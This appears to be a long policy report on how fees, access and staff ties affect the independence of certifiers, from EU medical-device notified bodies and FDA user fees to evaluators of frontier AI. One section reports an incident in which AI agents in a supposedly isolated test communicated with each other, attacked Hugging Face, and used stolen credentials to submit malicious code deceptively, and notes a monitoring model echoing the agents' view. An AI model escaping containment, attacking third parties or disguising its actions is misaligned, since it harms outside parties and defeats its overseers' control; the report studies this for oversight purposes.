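| Checks on notified bodies | Full reassessment every five years | Monitoring with joint teams at least every two years |
| Fees | Public, fair and reasonable | Commission may set levels; discounts for small firms |

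The proposal would therefore reduce checks on manufacturers while increasing supervision of their certifiers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Proposed EU medtech laws seek more predictable and efficient notified body oversight* (2026) says that joint teams would monitor notified bodies annually. More frequent visits would help national supervisors notice a notified body that was becoming lax, but only if the teams examine its certification decisions as well as its procedures.

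Setting fees centrally would stop notified bodies from undercutting each other on price, but they could still compete on leniency. They might even do so more, because they would have fewer other ways to attract clients.

The sharpest dispute is over unannounced audits. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, argues that notified bodies could still use them where needed and could spend less time on routine tasks that add little to patient safety. Notified bodies attacked the plan in an open letter. The TÜV-Verband, which represents TÜV Rheinland and similar companies, said in its July 2026 statement *Medizinprodukte* that many defects would come to light only after someone became suspicious or a patient was hurt. It also warned that the reform endangered notified bodies' finances, so they have a financial stake in the dispute.

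PIP's history gives each side some support. The FDA's findings in 2000 and the defect reports of 2006 and 2007 were good reasons for a surprise visit, so a for-cause rule could have exposed the fraud years earlier. But the notified body would have had to decide that it had cause, and a certifier that depends on a client has a reason not to. A compulsory audit removes that decision. On this point the notified bodies have the better argument, even though they would earn money from the extra visits.

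The proposal cannot become law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a final version. Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026, and the TÜV-Verband complained that day that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The UK government expected the EU to adopt the regulation in the second quarter of 2027.

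### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU AI Act uses the same kind of certifier for some high-risk AI systems. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body and its assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, and the body may not offer consultancy that would threaten its independence. It may demand the provider's training and test data and, if other evidence is insufficient, ask for access to the trained model.

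These rules deal with ownership and side contracts, but the provider still pays the notified body that assesses its system. The provider may choose any notified body designated for that type of system, in any member state. The AI Act also omits the MDR's joint assessments. A national authority assesses the applicant, and the Commission and other member states then have a short time to object, as little as two weeks if the applicant is accredited. The Commission can investigate later if it doubts that a notified body is competent. This system is closer to the one that existed before the fake-hip investigation than to the one that replaced it. American states would create the same weakness if they agreed to accept each other's independent verification organizations without supervising them jointly.

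Notified bodies will also check only a small part of high-risk AI. Providers of systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may do the same if they have fully applied recognised standards; otherwise they need a notified body. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing certification procedure, so a notified body checks it only if the product rules require one.

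The Commission's December 2025 proposal would have removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for medical devices. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this change on 7 May 2026, when they agreed on a separate package of amendments to the AI Act. A notified body that assesses AI in medical devices must therefore meet the AI Act's main independence and competence rules as well as the MDR's.

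That package took effect in July 2026 and also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses such as hiring and biometrics will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. Authorities have been able to designate notified bodies since August 2025, but few providers will need one before the new dates.

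Notified bodies have no role in approving general-purpose models, so a frontier lab would deal with a notified body only if it also sold a product such as a diagnostic device or a biometric system. Even then, the notified body would judge whether that product was fit for its intended use, not whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

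## The FDA and industry user fees

A company needs approval from the FDA, a public agency, to sell a new drug in the United States. It owes the same fee whatever the FDA decides. If the FDA rejects the drug, the company can't turn to another American reviewer, so it can't threaten to take its business elsewhere, as shipowners and device makers can. But drug companies together pay for more than three-quarters of the FDA's drug review program. If fees bias the agency's judgments, they do so through this dependence on the industry as a whole.

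### Fees in return for deadlines

Before 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70% of new medicines won approval abroad first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Companies lost sales while they waited, and some patients went without treatment. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. Congress must renew the act every five years and has done so six times.

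For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months. For priority applications, which cover drugs that could be a major improvement, the target is eight months. These are among 42 review goals listed in slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). The agency has made more than 250 other commitments, such as pilot programs and public reports.

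The FDA can meet a deadline by rejecting an application in a "complete response letter" that lists the obstacles to approval. Of the applications filed in fiscal year 2024, the FDA reports approving 76% of the priority ones and 68% of the standard ones in the first round of review. The Chamber complains that the agency sends too many of these letters for drugs it eventually approves, a complaint one would not expect if fees bought approvals.

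In fiscal year 2025, a company paid $4.3 million to submit a drug application with clinical data, and about $404,000 a year for each approved product. Each year the FDA uses a formula in the law to set the total it needs, then divides that total among the companies expected to pay. Approving more drugs mostly spreads the same total over more products, so the agency gains little money from an extra approval.

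### Depending on one client or on an industry

Industry user fees covered 7% of the cost of the FDA's drug review program in 1993. By fiscal year 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Together, the agency's fee programs supply about half of its budget, RAPS reports.

A single application fee is about 0.3% of the FDA's annual drug fee revenue, and a company can't withhold it without giving up the American market. In the inequality V > d × L, the future income that depends on pleasing any one company is therefore close to zero.

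The industry as a whole has more influence. If Congress let the act expire, the FDA could no longer collect the fees, and its reserves at the end of fiscal year 2025 would have lasted about eleven and a half weeks. Companies can't end the fees themselves, but their opposition would make it much harder for Congress to renew the act.

Unlike a certifier that depends on one client, an agency that depends on a whole industry has no particular reason to favour one company's product over another's. But it has a reason to keep companies content with the system, for example by offering quick reviews and frequent meetings. Any resulting leniency would be harder to detect than leniency in credit ratings, because every American drug goes through the same FDA, whereas economists could compare Moody's with S&P when only one of them charged issuers.

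The law is meant to keep fees from replacing public money. The FDA may spend the fees only if it also spends at least as much from general taxes on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $288 million in fiscal year 2025, and the agency spent $399 million. But the minimum doesn't rise with the number or complexity of applications, so fees have paid for most of the program's growth.

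### Negotiating the next five years

The FDA negotiates its goals with the companies it reviews. The trade groups PhRMA, BIO and CHPA represented the drug industry in the latest talks, according to RAPS. The law requires the FDA to hold a public meeting before the talks, consult patient and consumer groups at least monthly during them, and publish minutes.

Even so, industry gets much more time with the agency. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry between November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with other stakeholders. The count exaggerates the difference, because many of the industry sessions were small working groups that met on the same day, but those groups worked through the detailed proposals and draft wording. The agenda for the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026), held in September, lists BIO's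 representative alongside the head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs to present the proposed changes to drug review.

The FDA says that these talks cover resources and procedures, never policy. BIO adds that they can't change the legal standard for approving a drug. Both points matter, but resources also shape what an agency does. For the first ten years, the fees helped the FDA review and approve drugs faster, but the agency couldn't spend them on monitoring safety after drugs went on sale, which would have helped it discover mistaken approvals. The renewal that began in fiscal year 2003 allowed it to spend some of the fees on that monitoring.

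The FDA published its proposed commitments for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a summary by a law firm, describes several changes:

- An outside assessor would study first-round reviews and recommend ways to reduce avoidable rejections, missed deadlines and extensions.
- The FDA could extend a deadline once, by three months, while a company responds to problems found in a factory inspection.
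- Companies would pay half the application fee if their data included an early-stage trial based in the United States, although this change needs new legislation.

The FDA would learn more about delays than about false passes from the outside assessment. But it would continue to use fees for Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale.

The current user fee law expires on 30 September 2027, and the proposal to renew it has to reach Congress by 15 January 2027, according to the law firm Akin in *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. In November 2026 a senior FDA official said the midterm election results probably wouldn't affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

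### Approvals just before the deadline

If deadlines force the FDA to rush, drugs approved just before a deadline should have more safety problems later. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, tested this with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared safety withdrawals and new "black box" warnings, the FDA's most serious kind, for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline and drugs approved at other times.

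They found that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later had one of these problems, compared with 3% of the others. According to CTV News, the last-minute approvals included Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The FDA said it couldn't replicate the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that an FDA official also pointed out that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, insisted that it would not approve a drug before the drug was ready and could always refuse.

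Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records had also omitted many. The gap narrowed but remained large in the revised figures, which were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

These percentages are based on few cases, about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If five of those 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 10% and 7%, and the difference could easily be chance. The two sides also disagreed about basic facts, such as the share of the study's drugs that were approved near a deadline, which the study put at only 28%.

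*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used data covering more years and kinds of safety problem. It again found that approvals piled up before deadlines, and that drugs approved just before a deadline had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the last stage of a review, when staff settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage known risks.

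Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might put a deadline ahead of accuracy. Anyone can see a missed deadline, and Congress can respond quickly by cutting funds, but a bad approval may not be discovered for years, if ever. A false pass therefore has a low d in the inequality.

The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two co-authors also challenged the later paper, in *Time Enough for Safety*. The hardest problem for both deadline studies is that difficult applications take longer to review. A drug with puzzling safety data is more likely to be undecided as the deadline approaches, and more likely to cause harm no matter when the FDA approves it. Carpenter and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching similar drugs, but matching only accounts for differences that researchers can measure. The studies make it plausible that deadlines caused some false passes, but they don't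 establish how many.

### What faster review gained

In a 2008 paper in the *Journal of Health Economics*, the economist Mary Olson compared review times with later reports of serious adverse reactions and found more such reports for drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster. Her result doesn't depend on which approvals count as last-minute. But these reports are a rough measure of harm, because doctors don't report every reaction and may report more for a drug that is new or in the news.

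Slow reviews also harm patients, who have to wait for drugs that would help them. In the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2008, Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated both the benefits of PDUFA's faster reviews and the harm from unsafe drugs. They valued the benefits to patients and companies at $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000 years.

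On these numbers the act's benefits well exceeded its harms, though the two were measured differently. The gain in life-years is a dollar gain converted at $100,000 per life-year, and $7 billion to $11 billion of it went to producers. The loss includes only harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, not harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. However, the estimate for the withdrawn drugs was deliberately high, and the gain to patients alone, $7 billion to $20 billion, still exceeds it.

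Withdrawals also did not increase much overall. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that about 3.1% of new drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved between 1993 and 2000.

The Chamber credits PDUFA for faster reviews. The median approval now takes 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones, and about 70% of new medicines are approved first in the United States. But the money may not have had to come from industry. Carpenter and three colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2003 that extra staff appeared to explain the faster reviews, and that it mattered little whether fees or taxes paid for the staff.

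### The approval of aducanumab

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, raised a different concern. Biogen stopped its two main trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. After more data came in, one trial showed a small benefit at the high dose and the other showed none.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned. It used accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on an indirect sign of benefit while the company runs another trial. The sign was that the drug removed a protein called amyloid from patients' brains.

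In a December 2022 report on the case, the staff of two House of Representatives committees called the process "rife with irregularities". The FDA's internal review had counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges with Biogen in the year from July 2019, but the true number is unknown because officials didn't record every contact. The agency and the company also wrote a briefing document together for the advisers, and the committee staff found that it did not adequately represent disagreement inside the FDA. After reviewing the drug for nine months under the usual standard, the FDA switched to accelerated approval and decided within about three weeks.

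The FDA's internal review found nothing improper in the contacts, and the agency defended working closely with companies on serious diseases that lack good treatments. Patients' groups also pressed hard for approval. Biogen stopped selling the drug in 2024, after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage.

Biogen owed the same fees whatever the FDA decided, so fees don't explain the decision well. But successive PDUFA agreements have promised companies more communication with reviewers, and the FDA now receives over 4,500 meeting requests a year. These meetings can prevent badly designed trials, but they can also lead reviewers to see a struggling drug as a joint project, particularly if nobody keeps minutes or if reviewers and the company give the advisers a single agreed account.

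### Where cancer-drug reviewers went to work

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced the careers of 55 FDA medical reviewers who had worked on drugs for cancer and blood disorders between 2001 and 2010. They reported in the *BMJ* that 26 had left the agency and that 15 of these (58% of those who left and 27% of the whole group) later worked or consulted for drug companies.

Reviewers who expect to work in the industry may not want a reputation for being difficult. But they may also impress future employers by being rigorous and knowing the rules well. Bien and Prasad didn't compare the verdicts of reviewers who joined companies with those of reviewers who stayed. The study of departing credit analysts did make that kind of comparison, so its evidence of bias is much stronger. The FDA career figures show that the conflict of interest is common, but not how often it changes a decision.

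### Capture, a price for speed or political pressure

The argument that the FDA is captured rests mainly on its priorities. Companies help write the agency's goals, which emphasise speed, and for a decade user fees funded the approval of drugs but not their monitoring. The agency has long favoured something that companies want. Whether this is capture depends on whether the public also wanted it, as many patients did.

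The rush comes from the deadlines rather than the fees. An agency funded entirely by taxes would face the same rush if Congress gave it the same deadlines. The studies by Carpenter and his colleagues are about deadlines, so they can't show that industry money made reviewers lenient. Carpenter called the deadlines "kind of stand-ins for pressure" to approve.

That pressure comes from patients as well as companies. Both groups wanted new treatments sooner, and Congress was responding to them in 1992. An official who delays a good drug hears complaints from both, but the people a bad drug would hurt can't complain in advance because they don't yet know who they are. Ending the fees would not remove this imbalance.

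The most convincing interpretation is that PDUFA's faster reviews were probably worth the drawbacks, but that it gave companies too much say in what the FDA promised. There is little evidence that fees influence decisions on individual drugs, and the FDA's record here looks much better than that of the rating agencies. In the aducanumab case, the FDA seriously failed to keep enough distance from the drug's maker and to keep proper records, but one case can't establish a lasting bias.

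### Lessons for a levy on AI labs

A compulsory levy on frontier labs to fund a public reviewer would share the FDA's main advantage, because a lab that disliked a verdict couldn't switch reviewers or stop paying. But there are far fewer frontier labs than drug companies. The FDA collected annual fees on 2,781 products in fiscal year 2025. If five labs shared a levy equally, each would provide 20% of the reviewer's income, so depending on the industry would be much more like depending on a few clients.

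The FDA's formula offers a partial remedy. If the law sets the total budget first and then divides it among the remaining labs, the reviewer loses no funding when a lab stops developing frontier models or wins an exemption.

Who sets the deadlines would matter as much as the levy. Suppose labs agree to pay for a review in exchange for a decision within 30 days. A reviewer who discovers on day 25 that a model can evade a safety test may not have time to find out why. The agreement would then limit the investigation without anyone at the lab having to threaten the reviewer.

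A legislature or regulator should therefore set the deadlines after hearing from labs, independent researchers and the public. An expired deadline should never count as approval, and the reviewer should be able to extend a deadline when it finds something new. The FDA's proposed extension for factory problems is a modest example of this.

The reviewer also needs a goal for accuracy, since speed is much easier to measure. It could use part of the levy to fund retests of a sample of approved models after release, and publish how many should have failed. The levy could be permanent, and the legislature could review the goals separately every few years. Labs could still argue for faster reviews, but the reviewer's budget would not depend on reaching an agreement with them.

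## Money, access and staff ties between AI labs and their evaluators

No government yet charges AI labs a levy to pay for a public reviewer. The outside groups that test frontier models today are funded by donations, client fees or taxes, and even those that take no money from labs rely on them for access to models and computing power. Most of these groups evaluate models but don't certify them. Since few others have done this work, they are likely candidates to become auditors in Illinois or state-designated IVOs in California.

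### Who pays the evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most capable systems. Donations from foundations and individuals provide most of its funding. The UK government's AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess risks. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning that labs let it run their models without charge.

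Elizabeth Barnes, the head of METR, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She gave this as one example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation that a frontier lab employee makes or directs.

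METR's policy also commits it to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who criticises the field's ties to industry, quotes the policy's test in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). METR must ask whether publishing all of its staff's conflicts would leave a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" with materially less trust in the assessment. The test is sensible, but METR itself judges how that outsider would react.

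A separate METR policy, *How we protect confidential information* (2026), describes six levels of secrecy, which cover its relationships with labs and its funding as well as details of unreleased models. It tells staff not to comment on labs based on non-public information. Labs would be unlikely to share secrets without such a rule, but it may also leave an evaluator who learns something worrying with no way to tell the public.

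Apollo Research tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries, and Apollo generally asks whoever commissions its work to pay the market rate. It refuses pay that depends on the result, as well as grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a lab must stay out of that lab's evaluation. These published rules prevent a lab from rewarding a friendly evaluator in several ways, but they don't limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one lab.

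Governments pay for their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, so an unhappy lab can't cut their budgets. But these institutes have generally relied on labs' cooperation to see models before release. Commercial firms work for whoever hires them. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, for example, evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Axios).

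Donations also create dependence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026, according to its *Support us* page. Relying on a donor is less dangerous than relying on a lab's fee, because the donor has no model that needs to pass a test. But an evaluator with one dominant donor may avoid work that the donor dislikes, and the donor may have its own links to AI companies.

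### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

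METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about METR's terms with OpenAI. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free credits to run OpenAI's models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR needed the credits because three people could not have read all of it in six days.

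METR could spend the credits only on the investigation, so they were a weak reward for leniency. They mattered more as a way for OpenAI to control the investigation. OpenAI at first let METR process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and later 400 million when METR asked for more. A less helpful lab could have badly slowed the work without refusing any request.

The credits also paid for METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it relied on for most of its analysis. Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the incident, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger of the two sets were its own. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed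 no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

Using another company's model would have meant showing OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor, which OpenAI would probably have refused. OpenAI might have gotten a second opinion without sharing the transcripts by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the question on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. A certifier would need most of these missing answers to judge how well a lab manages its risks.

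The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In this inquiry, METR could run Sol but not the unreleased model most heavily involved, which OpenAI said it had also shut off from its own researchers.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's published report except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty of them, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR was also free to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

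OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, METR says it depends on good relationships with companies and worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions.

That footnote is rare direct evidence of how dependence affects an honest evaluator. In the inequality V > d × L, V includes future access as well as money. METR had no fee to lose, so the money part of V was zero, but METR says future access affected how it wrote. The report still contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and nobody has shown that any of its findings is wrong, so it doesn't look like a false pass. However, a lab could get a gentler tone and a narrower set of questions from an evaluator it never paid.

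A commenter on the online forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI alone for the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash, by law if necessary. The terms were still better than those METR first worked under. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found.

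SB 813, California's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), allows payment at market rates, but the state agency will have to decide how to treat help that isn't money, such as the free credits, since a large inquiry may be impossible without it (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier labs called for slowing development of the most capable AI. As the first step, they proposed "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that labs committed to giving these evaluators employee-like access.

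On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a network of evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent and control what they write. A lab may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings.
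2. Each lab should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the lab's board. Labs may redact only through a time-limited process that protects a short list of interests, such as security and privacy.
4. Labs may not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive such findings.
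5. Evaluators should have the same access as the lab's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

OpenAI announced on 16 November that its first embedded assessors would be Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

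*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week assessment, beginning in early December, of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who come in and decides on each request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

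Transluce will control the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information, a wider category than the letter allows. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the first assessments are supposed to focus on models during training and internal use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce is allowed to disclose what access it asked for and whether OpenAI refused.

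Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger effort, in which six people were embedded at OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI cannot ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

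Apollo soon used its right to describe its own limits. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. An evaluator that can say this in public has some bargaining power, but it still can't make the lab give it access.

Four organisations are better than one, but OpenAI has given each a separate task, so they won't systematically repeat one another's work. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The arrangements also depend on OpenAI's goodwill. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, and Transluce will write its first report while still hoping to do the fuller assessment.

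Working inside a lab for months also gives evaluators more chances to make friends there and hear about jobs. OpenAI seems aware of this, since the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The EU's AI Office is also taking an interest in embedded evaluations and has invited experts to a workshop on them, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

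### Shared staff and shared donors

In a November article, Bak-Coleman argues that the evaluators are too close to the industry to count as independent. The article traces links among AI companies, the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long funded work on AI risk. Wealthy people both invest in AI companies and fund the charities, the charities help start evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

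Curi reported closer ties in September. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. METR told Axios that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That timing means the two roles didn't overlap, but Curi's article doesn't report when OpenAI and Christiano began discussing the position.

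Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (December 2026) examines AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. The standard's employment question covers only whether evaluators work for the lab or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the lab last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals ask authors to disclose more. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

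Bak-Coleman found the gap in real assessments. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's pre-IPO assessment of the company, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job talks on its own disclosures page, which was Bak-Coleman's source, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them.

A lab's competitor can also hold a stake in its evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the assessment. Mowshowitz adds a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire could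 therefore have reasons to be too harsh on OpenAI or too kind to it.

The evaluators' best defence of these ties is that few other people can do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judging what models can do. Efforts to professionalise auditing also draw on former lab staff. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that former OpenAI staff founded AVERI, an institute that aims to set standards for AI audits.

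The shortage of experts justifies hiring people from labs, but it doesn't justify letting someone assess a company while negotiating a job there. Banning this would only take that person off that one project. The shortage is also no reason to leave recent employment off a disclosure checklist, because disclosing it doesn't reduce the number of experts available.

Bak-Coleman's broader argument about whether the public can trust these groups is persuasive, but it doesn't show that any evaluator reached a false verdict. Economists could check departing credit analysts' grades against other agencies' grades. Nobody can yet make that comparison for AI evaluators, because they rarely test the same model in the same way.

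### What five clients would do to a certifier

Rules for auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% to 15% of the firm's fees. If one of these groups became a certifier that charged fees, and its only clients were five frontier labs of equal size, each lab would supply 20% of its income, which is above even the looser limit.

If a certifier may get no more than a share c of its income from any one client, k labs can together supply at most k × c of that income. Any remainder has to come from elsewhere.

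| Labs served | Share from each lab with no other clients | Other income needed under a 15% cap | Other income needed under a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85% of total | 90% of total |
| 2 | 50% | 70% of total | 80% of total |
| 3 | 33% | 55% of total | 70% of total |
| 5 | 20% | 25% of total | 50% of total |

If each of the five labs paid $10 million, the certifier would need about $17 million from other clients to keep each lab's share of its revenue within a 15% cap, and $50 million to meet a 10% cap. But the labs differ in size, and if the largest paid $20 million and the other four paid $7.5 million each, the 10% cap would require $150 million of other income.

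Competition makes certifiers depend even more on individual labs. If three certifiers divided five labs and each lab used only one, at least one certifier would have no more than one lab as a client. A broad pool of certifiers has other advantages, but each would depend heavily on a few labs unless it also did a lot of other work.

Large accounting and consulting firms could meet the cap easily because they have thousands of other clients, but they would have to hire frontier AI experts from the same small pool. They might also sell other services to a lab's parent company or its major investors, and a cap that counted only the lab's own fees would miss that income.

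A cap on fees would also fail to address METR's dependence on labs for access. METR would pass because it gets no fees from any lab, but it can't investigate a lab that refuses to let it in. A useful rule would count free credits at their market price and require certifiers to disclose what access each lab had granted or refused, though it still couldn't measure how much a certifier fears losing access.

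### How frontier AI differs from the older industries

Some of these problems have precedents. A few banks supplied most of the mortgage deals that rating agencies graded, and European device makers have queued for scarce notified bodies. But none of the four older industries combined all of the following features:

- There are only a few clients. A notified body can seek work from thousands of device makers, whereas a certifier of frontier AI might have five possible clients.
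- Few people are qualified to certify. As with notified bodies, officials would hesitate to suspend a certifier that its clients couldn't easily replace.
- The lab controls access. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug until it sees the data, but today's outside evaluators mostly see what a lab agrees to show them. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method.
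- The product changes quickly. Ship surveyors work in five-year cycles, while an AI system that passed a test last month may behave differently today, as Fathom also notes.
- The tests are unsettled. A surveyor can measure how much steel has corroded, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer.
- The worst failures may be rare and very large. Thousands of mortgage defaults exposed the rating agencies' mistakes, but a certifier of AI might see no catastrophe for years and then one that dwarfs everything it owns.

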